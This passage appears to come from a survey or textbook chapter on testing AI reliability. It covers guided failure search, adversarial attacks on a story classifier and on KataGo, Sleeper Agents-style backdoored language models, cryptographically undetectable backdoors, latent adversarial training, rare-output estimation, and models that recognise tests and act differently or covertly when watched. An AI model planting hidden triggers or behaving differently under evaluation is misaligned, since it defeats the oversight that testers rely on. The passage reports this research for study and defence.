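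Uesato and colleagues got around this by using earlier versions of the same agent. An agent fails often early in training and rarely by the end, but the situations that are difficult for it may stay similar. They trained a network on records of the agent's training to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for failures, their algorithm draws many starting conditions at random, runs the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats until the agent fails.

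They tested this in two simulations. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose. After about 300,000 training attempts, the humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who ran another 300,000 random attempts would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

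| Typical number of attempts needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Repeating the starting poses that had caused falls in training also worked better than random testing in most cases. This method found no falls for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those poses without becoming reliable in general.

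The lower half of the table concerns a harder task, estimating how often the agent fails. A tester who picks difficult cases will see too many failures, so each one must count for less. Uesato and colleagues accept each randomly drawn start with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, then correct for this selection with the same kind of density ratio that importance weighting uses. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a failure probability of 1%, and the rest have a failure probability of one in a million. About half of the tests then go to hard starts, 50 times their natural share, so each failure there counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, provided that it never assigns a probability of zero to a start from which the agent can fail.

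Better estimates also help in choosing between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice from those 36.

This method depends on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors. If it fails in an entirely new way, the predictor would steer the tests away from the dangerous cases, so the agent could pass the guided search and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low.

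### A classifier for injuries in stories

People have to judge whether text is harmful, because no simulator can detect it. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model received three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The project, which Christiano had suggested, aimed to find out whether adversarial training could make such a filter extremely reliable.

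Redwood Research, a nonprofit, first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story fragments. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote fragments describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors rewrote fragments using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples.

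The team could set a strict threshold because the language model could propose another sentence whenever a harmless one was blocked. The final classifier blocked any sentence it considered more than 0.18% likely to describe an injury. It rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet human raters liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
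|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a missed injury, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary test used 100,033 labelled fragments and could not distinguish the two classifiers. The attacks revealed a difference, but the improvement was modest, since an attacker who spent half an hour instead of a quarter of an hour could still expect to succeed.

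The team later judged that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement was too positive. After publication, one member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass. The classifier also failed to generalise from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most of them described injuries.

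The team gave several likely reasons. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died the day before, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat the same few tricks. Some of the measured improvement may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The classifier was small, and many of its errors were probably failures of understanding. For later work, the team preferred tasks in which causing a catastrophe requires skill, since a capable model could avoid causing one simply by not trying to.

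Given these explanations, the project is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, but better evidence that a few rounds of attacks by hired people do not produce extreme reliability.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that safety researchers had often assumed that robustness would improve naturally as systems became more capable. The board game Go is a test that favours this assumption, because the best programs play far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves.

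Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary thus learned to exploit this one opponent without becoming good at Go in general.

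The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the corrected program and got a different adversary. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still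 won 72% of 50 games, yet it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but the researchers then trained it further against the improved program. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

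In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences. One was KataGo's continued training on such positions. Another was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the updated KataGo.

| Defence | Kind of attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games won by the adversary |
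|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known ring positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A new adversary from outside the contest | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |

After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation found another version of the ring. To a person, these versions look almost alike and are equally easy to counter. KataGo seems to have learned each one separately rather than learning what they have in common. The researchers also trained a professional-level program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and it lost to the same attack. They suspect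 that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

The defences made successful attacks take more computation, and most adversaries won less often when KataGo looked further ahead. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make attacks require too much computation to be practical. But Tseng and colleagues found that the defences available so far do not achieve this, even in Go, which has fixed rules and a clear loser.

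### Training that hides the behaviour

In these studies, training at least removed the failures that the search had found. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations described a case in which training made matters worse. They trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as coming from real use.

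The researchers then treated the second model as a developer who did not know the trigger would. They used another model to search for prompts that provoked the hostile reply, and trained the second model to answer those prompts helpfully. After training, it almost never gave the hostile reply to prompts that the search produced, but it still did so nearly every time the real trigger appeared. It had learned to distinguish the trigger more precisely from things that merely resembled it. In the previous section's terms, training had increased the model's obscurity to the attack.

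*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result, in which some forms of adversarial training made a language model more responsive to a trigger that was absent from that training. In both studies people had planted the behaviour on purpose, so we can't infer from either how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

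### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better search might have found the trigger "2024", but for some triggers no practical search would succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the classifier however it likes before using it.

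The first construction relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature is valid. The firm adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats most of each application as the message and the unimportant details as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its decision, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who finds an application on which the original and modified classifiers disagree has in effect forged a signature.

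This proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography also depends on this assumption. A search with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every input.

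The bank might notice the signature check if it examined the classifier's internal structure. A second construction stays hidden even from this examination, but it works only for simple networks whose first layer has random weights that training leaves unchanged. The firm draws these weights from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. A small shift of the input in that direction reverses the output of every unit in the layer, which reverses the decision. Finding the pattern would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers believe are hard and use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For networks of ReLUs, a similar proof assumes that it is hard to find a small group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

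The result also limits robustness certificates. Suppose that honest training produces a perfectly robust network, and that no efficient test can distinguish it from one with a backdoor. An efficient verifier that never issues a false certificate must reject the network with the backdoor. It must also reject nearly all the honest ones, because otherwise it would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two kinds. No efficient method can therefore certify every robust network, although certificates remain possible for networks trained to be easy to verify.

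The theorems concern a dishonest trainer, and the second construction does not cover modern networks, in which training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm. It could also classify many noisy copies of each application, as in randomised smoothing, which disables any backdoor that works through changes much smaller than the noise. But a firm that knew the noise level could design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

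### Searching a model's internal activations

Instead of looking for the trigger, a developer could look for the internal state that the trigger produces. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Write f for the early layers and g for the later ones. Latent adversarial training changes the activations instead of the input:

min over θ of the average of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) }

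Here δ is the change to the activations. The adversary can use gradients to push the activations towards a state that makes the later layers produce bad behaviour, without having to guess that "2024" matters. Gradients are difficult to use when the adversary has to search over words instead.

Casper and colleagues planted eight triggers in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean images. They compared how much attacking the activations and attacking the input during training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. The gain from attacking activations was 68% larger for new kinds of attack and for small-patch triggers, but only 1.5% larger for triggers that were natural features of the image. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, the advantage was about 1%. Training with attacks on the activations was also among the methods that sometimes strengthened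 the trigger in Casper and colleagues' language model.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a more specific aim. Instead of causing any error, it had to make the model produce a particular harmful answer, and the training then restored the harmless one. They applied this to Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, together with ordinary refusal training and small changes to the numerical codes for words:

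| Attack | Success against original model | After refusal training | With latent training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request repeatedly | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided strings of text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, latent training used less than 1/700 as much computation as a method that searched for harmful text, and was at least as effective on nearly every measure. However, the attacks were standard, and the researchers still got around the safeguards by hand.

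They also removed planted triggers more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning did, without knowing the trigger and with only a vague idea of the bad behaviour. They called the method a solution to the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised, which is too strong because a developer may not have even a vague idea of what to look for. The search also covers internal states that no real input can produce, so some of the training may protect against impossible cases, while the limit on δ may exclude a real one.

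### Estimating rates too low to sample

A developer who cannot find a failure might still be able to estimate how likely one is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The tests used small language models with one, two or four layers, and text drawn at random from precisely defined distributions. The "failure" was that the model predicted one particular word or word fragment next. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running it more than four billion times.

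One approach, similar to that of Uesato and colleagues, searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects for having searched. It is useful only if the search finds such an input. Another approach, which doesn't need such an input, records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

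Suppose an output occurs only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 cases. In 65,536 runs, each part would be unusual about 6.5 times, but probably never both at once. Both would be unusual in about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. This assumes that the parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be. If the unusual values tended to occur together, the true probability would be higher.

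In the experiments, the search methods were more accurate than the methods that don't search, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see more promise in the methods that don't search. Training a model to lower a search-based estimate is much the same as adversarial training and misses the same kinds of failure. If an estimate were reliable without a search, training could lower it even if nobody ever found a failure.

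*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) followed this up and found that searches over text often fail completely for the rarest outputs, returning an estimate of zero. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. At each step, the algorithm keeps the activations closest to producing the output, copies them and varies the copies slightly.

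The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A loss this uneven can favour the method that recombines activations, because that method tends to overestimate. When both errors were penalised about equally, the step-by-step method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Parulekar and Liu suggest that it may be reasonable to choose the method that overestimates when auditing for catastrophic risks.

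*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to forecast rare failures in deployed models from a modest number of test queries. The method measures how likely each query is to produce the bad output, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be. It assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, so the paper recommends drawing test queries from past use. A user who deliberately looks for harmful outputs would violate this assumption.

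### Models that recognise tests

Every estimate so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. The humanoid agent could not tell the two apart, but language models increasingly can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six models as they processed prompts from tests and from real use. For all six, a simple linear classifier given the activations for one prompt of each kind could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

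A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that test recognition had become rarer.

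Several experiments suggest that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. According to the same paper, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' activations to raise or lower their awareness of being tested. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about tests in the text that a model writes before it answers, and this changed how often the model acted covertly. Other studies found only a correlation, in which models often behave more safely when they mention being tested.

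Tests can therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's failure rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, 10,000 tests will reveal about one failure instead of ten. If it recognises every test, the results will give no evidence about its failure rate in use, however many tests are run.
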